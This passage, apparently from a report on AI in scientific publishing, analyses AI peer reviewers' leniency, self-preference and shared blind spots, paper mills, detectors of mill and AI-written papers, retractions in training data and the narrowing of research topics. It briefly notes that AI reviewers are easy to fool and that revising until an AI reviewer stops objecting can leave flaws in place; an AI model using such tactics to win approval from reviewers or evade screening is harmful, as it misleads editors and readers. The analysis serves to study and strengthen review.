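To compare the scores with human judgment, Li, Gu and colleagues asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to judge 15 pairs of papers, each with one human paper and one AI paper. Two people compared each pair without being told who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

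The 15 pairs were those in which the AI paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average. The AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the AI paper in these pairs, so the check reveals little about the other 85. The sample is also small. The percentages amount to 17 judgments against 10, and if people had no preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The check suggests that the largest leads didn't reflect quality as people saw it, but it doesn't establish that people generally prefer the human papers.

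The AI reviewers also marked down papers about the failures and risks of AI models, such as audits for bias. Li, Gu and colleagues paired these papers with ones that proposed new methods and had the same score from human reviewers. The three models scored the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Some stayed below the acceptance threshold through six rounds of revision and review, though ICLR's human reviewers had accepted several of them. If AI reviewers do the same in other fields, they will filter out the kind of contrary evidence that can stop a false claim.

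### Benchmarks of AI reviewers

How lenient an AI reviewer is depends heavily on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' scores for 898 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with human reviewers' scores. Most models gave higher scores than people did. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher on average. But GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did, so a conference could remove much of the leniency by choosing a different model.

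Nearly all 12 models also criticized papers for lack of clarity less often than people did, and many criticized them more often for being hard to reproduce. The models could still give polished writing higher scores, because a model's score can depend on features of the text that it never mentions in its comments.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference more directly. Three AI agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code) each wrote 39 computer science papers. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers, with access to the code and experiment records.

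| Reviewer | Papers by Claude Code | Papers by Codex | Papers by Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Scores differed most between reviewers. Codex graded all the papers strictly, while Kimi Code graded them all generously and scored its competitors' papers above its own. The researchers conclude that a reviewer's severity affects scores more than any tendency to favor its own papers.

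One comparison in the table still looks like self-preference. Codex scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while Claude Code scored its own 0.6 points above Codex's and Kimi Code, which wrote neither set, also put Claude Code's ahead, by 0.5. But Codex may have had a good reason. When the researchers inspected the files, they found that results or settings in the paper didn't match the experiment in 5% of Codex's papers and 31% of Claude Code's. Any reviewer that checks the files and cares about such mismatches should prefer Codex's papers.

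The same study included a reviewer that reads only the manuscript, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. On 200 human-written ICLR papers, it scored accepted papers 0.25 points above rejected ones. The gap in the human scores was 1.52 points, partly because those scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. The Stanford reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, between the rejected human papers (5.34) and the accepted ones (5.59). The three agents that could see the files gave the same papers an average 0.85 points lower, but access to the files may explain only part of that difference because the reviewers also differed. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

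Self-preference may also be weaker when a question has a clear answer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether AI reviews had caught them. Judges credited their own company's models with slightly fewer catches than the other judges did, by 1.4 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 0.2 on machine learning papers, whereas self-preference would have led them to credit more. The judges had little room for taste because they were working from a list of the planted errors, which reviewers don't have when they score a paper's importance.

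### When models miss the same flaw

An AI reviewer can be perfectly impartial and still let through an AI author's mistakes, because it may believe the same false things. Suppose the author's model and the reviewer's model each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they always miss the same flaws, both miss it in 20% of cases, and the second model adds nothing. In between, the share is

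0.04 + 0.16*r*,

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

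Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it isn't a value for *r*, which depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. Both matter for the feedback loop. A reviewer that shares the author's mistake about zinc will approve the false claim, but one that is wrong in a different way may object to it.

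Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, linked such shared mistakes to favoritism. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers needed a measure of similarity that allows for this. In its simplest form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

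where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

Nine models judged answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

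A judge can show this kind of favoritism without recognizing a paper's style. If it holds a false belief, it will mark an answer that repeats that belief as correct. Neither rewriting a paper to disguise its AI origins nor hiding the author's identity would remove the problem.

### Does mixing model families help?

A natural remedy is to use reviewers from several companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of short passages and decided, for example, whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the first set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

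*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

A majority vote of nine independent judges with this accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Adding more models with the same correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes.

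If *r* is also about 0.39 for flaws in papers, then in the earlier example the author's and reviewer's models would both miss about 10% of flaws. That is roughly midway between sharing no misses beyond chance and sharing half of them. But Kohli's questions were about everyday language, and people often disagreed about the answers, so the correlation could be quite different for errors in science.

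Voting is also the wrong way to use a panel when the aim is to find flaws. If eight reviewers miss a wrong equation and the ninth points to it, an editor can check the equation and ignore the vote, so the panel needs only one reviewer to catch the flaw. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports mixed results on whether at least one model in a group answers an exam question correctly. All 17 models failed on 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, which no method of combining their answers could fix. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right.

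AI reviewers of papers seem to overlap less than Kohli's judges. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors different reviewing systems caught in astrophysics papers and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. Two of the best systems, Claude Code with detailed instructions and the researchers' own Skepthical, had a correlation of 0.27 overall and only about 0.04 on errors in numbers and citations. Claude Code wrote small programs to check calculations, while Skepthical has to download and read the papers that a manuscript cites.

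Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors and Claude Code caught 27%. With nearly independent misses, the two together would catch about 60%. Both systems used a Claude model, although Skepthical also used models from Google and OpenAI. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers too, but never did. What the systems checked may therefore matter at least as much as who built their models.

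### Reviewers trained on past reviews

Developers can train AI reviewers on the reviews that conferences publish, and AI now writes many of those. This creates a second feedback loop, in which new AI reviewers learn their standards from earlier ones.

A simple calculation shows how leniency could build up. Suppose human reviewers score papers fairly, and each new AI reviewer is half a point more generous than the average review in its training data. If AI wrote a share *s* of those reviews, the new reviewer's leniency is

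0.5 + *s* × (leniency of the previous AI reviewer),

which settles at 0.5/(1 − *s*). That is about 0.6 points if AI wrote 20% of the reviews, 1 point if it wrote half and 5 points if it wrote 90%. As in the experiments on model collapse, fresh human data keep the error bounded, and training on old reviews as well as new ones would help. But human reviewers could also become more generous if they got used to AI scores, and then this limit wouldn't hold.

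Shared blind spots are harder to fix than leniency, which is easy to correct by subtracting points. If AI reviewers overlook false background claims, their published reviews contain no objections to such claims, and a model trained on those reviews learns that none are needed. Goel and colleagues also found that a model gains less from training on another model's answers when the two are similar, because the answers contain little it hasn't already learned. Training an AI reviewer on reviews by similar models would therefore add little to what it can detect.

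Even human reviews may be poor training data for a model meant to find errors. Zubeldia and colleagues tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, and it caught less than 2% of the planted errors. Its small size may be the main reason. But published reviews also contain few examples of the work needed to find an error, such as redoing a calculation or opening a cited paper, so a model trained on them can learn to sound like a reviewer without learning to check a paper's claims.

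Training on past reviews also makes AI reviewers harder to test, because a model that has memorized a paper's human scores can match them without evaluating the paper. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 in their experiment because its training data probably included the original reviews.

### Writing to please the reviewer

Authors can now ask an AI reviewer for comments before they submit, revise the paper, and repeat until the comments are favorable. This can improve the paper. In the simulated conference, the average score GPT-5.5 gave rejected papers rose after revision guided by AI reviews, from 4.99 to 5.29 for human papers and from 5.37 to 5.80 for AI papers. Some of the rise may be chance, since papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time even if nobody changes them.

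Li, Gu and colleagues checked whether the revisions had fixed the problems. For 22 revised papers, they listed the complaints that the AI reviewers had made about the original version but not about the revision. Rewriting could have fixed the problems behind 174 of these complaints, and it fixed 81. The other 93 problems remained, although the reviewers no longer mentioned them. Another 56 complaints were requests for things that rewriting can't supply, such as a comparison with another method. AI reviewers don't raise the same points every time, so some complaints would probably have disappeared without any revision. An author who revises until the reviewer stops objecting can't assume that the problems are gone.

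*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that a model asked to anticipate criticism can alter a paper's claims before any reviewer sees them, and that an AI judge can prefer the altered version. The change may be an improvement if the original claim was too strong. But if a model changes "zinc deficiency doubles the risk of insomnia" to "zinc deficiency may contribute to insomnia", the claim still has no evidence behind it, and a reviewer has less to object to.

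Authors can also raise AI scores without improving the science, because AI reviewers are easy to fool (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*).

Honest authors can weaken review too, if they and the journal use the same model. Suppose the model always misses the same 20% of flaws, and an author fixes everything it finds. The journal's AI review will then miss every flaw that remains. King and Worthington propose that authors revise with a public prompt and the editor then runs a second review with a private one. This reduces the risk only as far as the private prompt makes the model check for different things. An editor would probably gain more from a reviewer that works differently, such as one that reads the cited papers or reruns the code.

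## Can screening keep mass-produced papers out?

A paper mill is a business that mass-produces papers and sells places on the author list, often to researchers who need publications for a job or a promotion. Because mills keep adding false claims, they can fill the literature with errors even if each claim later dies out. Journals use screening software to find these papers before reviewers spend time on them, but AI has made mill papers harder to tell from genuine ones.

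### How mills get papers published

A paper mill usually works from a template and changes details such as the gene or the disease from one paper to the next (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*). It may invent the data and reuse images from earlier papers. It can then send the manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it.

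Even good screening is much less effective when a paper mill can submit the same paper to many journals. If each journal independently stops 90% of mill papers, a paper submitted to ten journals has a 65% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Journals could reduce that chance by telling each other which papers they flagged, but then an honest paper flagged by mistake at one journal would have trouble getting published at any of them.

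Some editors seem to cooperate with the mills. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined the journal *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. It identified 45 suspicious editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 30.2% of the papers that the journal later retracted. Selecting editors with many retractions makes some concentration inevitable, but 25 of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group of editors sent their own papers mostly to one another.

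Other businesses act as brokers. One, ARDA, lists journals in which it guarantees publication, and its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a large index of journals, dropped some of them, ARDA took them off its list and added others. One listed journal, which covers HIV/AIDS care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Anyone could notice that mismatch without software, and screening software can't keep such papers out if the people running a journal want to publish them.

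Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all papers. If those rates continued, the ratio of suspected mill papers to retracted papers would double about every 2.75 years. But researchers can count only the mill papers that someone has noticed, so part of the growth may come from more people looking for them.

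### What AI changed

Older mill papers were often easy to recognize. To get past plagiarism checks, mills ran copied text through software that swapped words for synonyms, which turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". A language model can rewrite the same text in normal English. Image generators can produce a new picture for each paper, so there is no earlier copy to find.

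AI also makes it easy to produce papers from real data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interview and examination data from about 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year round, and anyone can download it. The latest round has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. If none of these variables were related, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still give about 12,000 positive results. A program can run all the tests, and a language model can write a paper about each positive result.

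Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to early October. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a link with depression. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of these links remained statistically significant. The other 15 may still be real, but the evidence for them is weak. The correction also didn't account for tests that researchers ran but didn't publish.

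Many researchers used only part of the data. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. This makes selective reporting possible, and rerunning the published analysis wouldn't reveal it.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for similar growth in papers using 36 health datasets. They projected the 2014–2022 trend forward and found nine datasets with far more papers than expected and increasingly similar titles. For CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share of titles containing "trends" rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Researchers published 23,005 papers using the nine datasets in 2025, about 11,600 more than projected.

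Not all of these extra papers are false or come from mills. Some datasets had new data, and Spick and colleagues couldn't tell a mill from many individuals who each use a chatbot. They add that the old warning signs, such as strange synonyms, are rare in such papers.

### How the detectors work

One kind of detector learns to recognize the wording typical of papers from paper mills. *The landscape of biomedical research*, which mapped papers by the wording of their abstracts, showed why this might work. Retracted papers clustered together, and they made up 11.8% of the papers in one small area of the map.

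Scancar and colleagues built such a detector using cancer research. They collected 2,202 retracted mill papers and as many papers that they presumed genuine, and split each title and abstract into sentences. They then trained BERT, an older language model suited to sorting text, to predict which group a sentence came from. The detector averages the scores of a new paper's sentences and flags the paper if the average is high enough.

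The detector correctly classified 91% of the retracted papers and controls that it hadn't seen in training, catching 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagging 4% of the controls. On a separate collection from volunteers who look for manipulated images, it again caught 87% and wrongly flagged 1%. Scancar and colleagues then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 9.87% of them. The annual share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

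The detector flagged 9.87% of cancer papers, but this is not an estimate of how many come from mills. Most of the presumed genuine papers came from four leading journals, Nordic countries or highly cited Taiwanese research, and an ordinary honest paper may look less like these. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary papers, false alarms alone could explain the result. But it also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found problems such as incorrect gene sequences or misidentified cell lines. The detector had no information about those problems, so its flags are probably not all false alarms.

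Image checks look for pictures reused across papers. Software converts each picture into a short numerical description that changes little if someone crops or rotates the picture, then searches other papers for similar descriptions. A person inspects the matches. Richardson and colleagues used duplicates that people had reported to connect 2,213 papers into clusters through shared images. Papers in the same cluster tended to appear around the same time and with the same publishers, as one would expect if mills produced them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers. Image checks do little against newly generated pictures, or against NHANES papers that contain only tables and charts.

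Network checks look at the people involved instead of the content. If a journal retracts 0.25% of its papers, an editor who accepted 200 would average half a retraction, so ten would be very suspicious. Richardson and colleagues used a version of this test that allows for changes in the retraction rate over time. Similar checks can find authors who repeatedly get the same editor, or groups of papers that mainly cite one another. It is harder to use AI to disguise these patterns than to disguise bad prose. But the patterns take time to build up, and an honest editor in a field that paper mills target may also handle many bad papers.

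### Detecting AI-written text

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. Pangram learns to distinguish human from AI writing using examples of both. GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested detector versions from June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Three leading models wrote some passages from a short prompt and others after reading five samples of a particular author's work. The table gives the results for scientific writing.

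| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 165 | 1 of 99 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 1 of 165 | 0 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, gave Pangram a harder test by having 23 models reduce human-written abstracts to their key points and turn these back into abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewritten abstracts it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

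In both tests, Pangram rarely mistook purely human text for AI text. The results also suggest that detectors miss much more AI text when the model starts from a person's writing, although the abstracts were shorter than Epoch's passages and came from different models. A mill that wants to avoid detection can give the model real papers to imitate.

The low false alarm rates depend on which labels count as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can label text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and accepted less confident verdicts. Pangram's rate also rose considerably with mixed labels. A journal that treats every mixed label as evidence of AI use will wrongly accuse many more people.

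### Most flagged papers can be honest

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the papers it flags if mill papers are rare. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from mills. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, 3% of them from mills, and its detector catches 90% of mill papers and correctly clears 95% of honest ones. It would flag 270 mill papers and 485 honest ones, so about 64% of the flagged papers would be honest.

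- Of the 300 mill papers, the detector flags 270.
- Of the 9,700 honest papers, it flags 485.
- It flags 755 papers in total, and 270/755, or about 36%, come from mills.

An editor who rejected every flagged paper would turn away 485 honest papers to stop 270 mill papers. If the detector cleared 99% of honest papers instead of 95%, it would flag only 97 honest papers, and 74% of flagged papers would come from mills. That percentage also depends on the share of a journal's submissions that come from mills. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 70% of the papers flagged by their detector would come from mills.

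A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Among the 755 flagged papers, such a check with the same accuracy would flag 243 mill papers and about 24 honest ones, so 91% of the papers flagged twice would come from mills. Two text classifiers trained on the same retracted papers would probably make many of the same mistakes, so an image check or a request for the original data would be a better second step.

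Three journals already use the cancer detector on new manuscripts. They never reject a paper because of the detector alone, and a person makes the final decision. They also don't tell authors about a flag, because mills could use that information to change their templates. An honest author may therefore not know why a paper is taking so long and can't respond to the suspicion.

### AI writing and fraud are different things

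An AI-text detector is a poor way to find fraud, because honest biologists may use a model to improve their English and a mill can pay people to write false papers by hand. If the 89% share of biomedical papers with signs of AI assistance held for honest papers, and all mill papers had such signs too, a paper flagged by a perfect detector of AI assistance would have a 3.4% chance of coming from a mill, compared with 3% for a paper picked at random.

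An AI-text detector makes more sense where the rules restrict AI writing itself. In 2026, NeurIPS used the detector Pangram on submissions to its position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. Those rejections concern how authors wrote their papers and don't show that the arguments were wrong or that anyone committed fraud.

Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier evidence that detectors wrongly flag human-written text as AI-generated more often when the writer isn't a native English speaker. Researchers in this group also have more reason to use AI to polish their writing, so they are more likely to be falsely accused if an editor confuses AI assistance with fraud.

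Mill detectors may be biased against Chinese researchers. The cancer detector flagged 36% of papers whose first author worked in China, compared with 2% from the United States. Mills do sell many papers in China, but the detector may partly have learned how Chinese scientists write about cancer. Scancar and colleagues find it reassuring that 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China, since a detector biased against Chinese authors should miss few of their papers. However, about 90% of all the mill papers in the test probably came from China too, so we would expect roughly the same result with or without bias. A better test would use many ordinary Chinese papers verified as genuine.

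Some publishers have restricted whole categories of research. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. This rule stops most formulaic papers without requiring anyone to guess who wrote them. But it also shuts out careful researchers who can't afford to collect their own data. Paper mills may also switch to other datasets, as they switch to other journals when an index drops one.

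### Yesterday's fakes

Screening has its own feedback loop. A detector learns from paper-mill papers that people have already caught, and its examples of genuine research may include some they missed.

Suppose a developer trains a new detector on 2,000 known mill papers and 2,000 randomly chosen papers that nobody has questioned. If 5% of the unquestioned papers come from a new AI-written template, 100 of them will be labeled genuine. If only ten of the known mill papers use the same template, it appears ten times as often among papers labeled genuine as among those labeled fake, and the detector learns to let it through. Papers that use the template then remain unquestioned and can enter the next training set. The developer may not notice, because a test on known mill papers would still give good results.

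Scancar and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing genuine papers from places with few known mill papers, which is also why their examples were so unlike ordinary research. The number of papers their detector flagged stopped rising after 2022, and they offer three possible explanations. Journals may have become better at stopping mills, PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers, or mills may have switched to new templates after AI arrived, in which case the detector is missing the newest fakes.

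Nakajima and Mizuno measured a similar problem in AI-text detection. They trained detectors on text from a company's earlier models, set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and tested it on abstracts rewritten by the company's next model. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewritten abstracts for 18 of 20 new models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had changed most.

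Detectors still made errors even when their training covered every model. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model. Together, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of the abstracts that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten.

Journals could weaken the loop by regularly checking a random sample of papers that no detector flagged. They could ask for laboratory records and original images, or repeat an NHANES analysis with all the available years. Any fakes they found would show what the detectors were missing and provide new training examples.

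### How long retraction takes

Even when someone identifies a bad paper, it can stay in the literature for years. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median time from publication to retraction of 18 months, and 31% of retractions took more than three years. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found a median of 805.5 days, or about 2.2 years. These figures leave out papers that journals should have retracted but never did, so they understate the problem.

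In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) counted 46,087 retractions and found rates ranging from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. A high rate can mean that a publisher accepted many bad papers, worked harder to remove them, or both. After buying Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years.

Most suspected mill papers remain in the literature. *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Cheng, Yang and Allen, 2026) found 10,409 retractions of mill papers up to 2024. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers over the past 20 years, which would mean journals have retracted fewer than 3%.

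Mill papers can influence other research before anyone retracts them. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, examined 385 citations in systematic reviews to mill papers that were eventually retracted. About a third of the citations came after the retraction, and a retraction check could have prevented only those.

### Removing papers from indexes and training data

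Indexes such as Scopus and Web of Science can drop a whole journal, which hurts the journal because many universities count only publications in indexed journals. But each index drops only about a hundred journals a year, and Richardson and colleagues found about ten times that many publishing mill papers.

AI developers could remove retracted papers from their training data by checking it against the free Retraction Watch database, but this doesn't always happen. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, and for 79% of these, nothing in it mentioned the retraction. Retraction information is easy to get, since the open catalog OpenAlex correctly marked 392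 of 397 retracted papers in another of Gracia's tests. Companies with closed models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how well they remove retracted papers.

Models trained without information about retractions can't reliably identify retracted articles later. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 retracted articles. Each model labeled more than 80% of them as not retracted.

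Deleting a retracted paper from the training data leaves its claims in the papers that cite it. Keeping the paper with a clear label might work better, because the model could learn that the claim is unreliable. Gracia tested labels on passages from European Union laws that contained official corrections. When five models saw the original and corrected passages without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time. With labels giving the date and identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. The labels were part of the question, so the result supports labeling documents in search results, but it doesn't show that labels in training data would work as well.

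Developers could also use a mill detector to remove suspicious papers that no journal has retracted. Using the cancer detector this way would remove more than a third of the cancer papers from Chinese institutions, including an unknown number of honest ones. Some of those could contain the only evidence against a popular false claim. A search system could instead show readers that a paper was flagged and look for independent studies that support or contradict it.

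## Is AI narrowing what scientists study?

If AI drew scientists to the same topics, each published copy of a false claim would prompt more manuscripts that repeat it (a higher *k*), and fewer scientists would work on the alternatives. But much of the evidence for this fear is about kinds of sameness other than shared topics.

Papers can resemble one another in wording, ideas, citations or topics. If ten sleep laboratories polish their papers with the same chatbot, all ten may favor the word "underscore" even though one studies zinc and another jet lag. Ten other laboratories may all study zinc but test different hypotheses, or test the same hypothesis but cite different work.

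AI has clearly changed scientists' wording. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words became markedly more common and 199, including *good* and *happen*, became rarer. Use of *delve* peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. But the variety of words within a typical passage showed no clear break in any of the five disciplines they studied.

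### Do models suggest the same ideas?

Different models often give similar answers even when a question has many good ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each. They measured the similarity of answers by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote some version of "time is a river".

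Randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this isn't a matched baseline, because such pairs usually answer different requests. If fifty people were asked for a metaphor about time, they would probably mention rivers too. Also, most of the requests were for creative writing, not science.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, did compare models with scientists. They gave AI research systems sets of five related papers and asked for a new idea. The systems used five language models, and most could search for further papers. They produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. The distances in the table also come from embeddings, and larger distances mean less similar texts.

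| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two texts in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. Mathematics was the only exception among the 12 fields. Mixing models closed about a third of the gap, with ideas from two different models 0.570 apart on average. GPT-5.4, probably the strongest of the five models, produced the least varied ideas.

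The comparison with the starting papers is somewhat unfair to AI. The systems had to build on all five papers, while a human paper counted as follow-up work if it cited any one of them, even in passing. Scientists also choose among a model's suggestions, so a list of similar ideas narrows research only if they pick from it without adding their own.

### Do models change what scientists cite?

The best evidence that AI broadens scientists' reading comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025). *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* examined 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. It counted authors as AI adopters from their first preprint whose abstract showed signs of AI use, then compared them with similar authors who had not adopted it. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

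Adopters also cited more widely. Their references were about 0.4 years newer and had slightly fewer citations, and adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing similarly began to open more books and newer, less-cited papers, compared with those who came through Google.

These comparisons can't prove that AI caused the change, because authors chose when to adopt it and may have been changing their research at the same time. Output is particularly hard to interpret, because an author is counted as an adopter by posting a paper.

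Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, while the reverse was true among AI-assisted papers. If editors can no longer learn much from the prose, they may rely more on an author's reputation, which would hurt newcomers and could work against unusual research.

Models behave differently when they choose citations themselves. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 computational linguistics papers and had six models write replacements with the same number of references. The models saw each paper's title, the section heading and the sentences before and after the gap. Another model judged whether each new sentence supported the cited work, contrasted with it or only mentioned it.

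People wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. Where a person had contrasted the work, the models kept the contrast in only about 35% to 51% of cases and wrote a supporting sentence in 13% to 31%. The models also generally chose more heavily cited papers, as they do when they invent references. For contrasting citations, they chose work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work people chose.

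A model given only part of a paper may have no sign that its authors disagree with someone, so the test probably exaggerates how much criticism would be lost in real use. But giving GPT-5.1 web search barely changed the result. The models also avoided the human bias toward citing oneself or direct collaborators, which people did in 7% to 10% of cases and no model did in more than 1.6%.

Both results can be true, because Liu and colleagues measured what models choose, while Kusumegi's team measured what people cite when they have models to help them. People may use AI search to find newer papers and ignore the famous old ones it suggests. The loss of contrasting citations is the bigger danger in the feedback loop. The belief about β-amyloid spread because authors left out contrary papers, and a model that presents disagreement as support would make such papers even harder to notice.

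### AI methods and the range of topics

The most prominent evidence of narrowing is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a *Nature* study by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026). They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 310,957 of the papers (0.75%) as using AI, and its classifications largely agreed with those of human experts.

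Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage remained among people with similar early careers, though this comparison can't rule out every difference between the groups.

To measure the range of topics, they placed each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. For a sample of papers at points *p*₁ to *pₙ*, with average position *c*, they calculated

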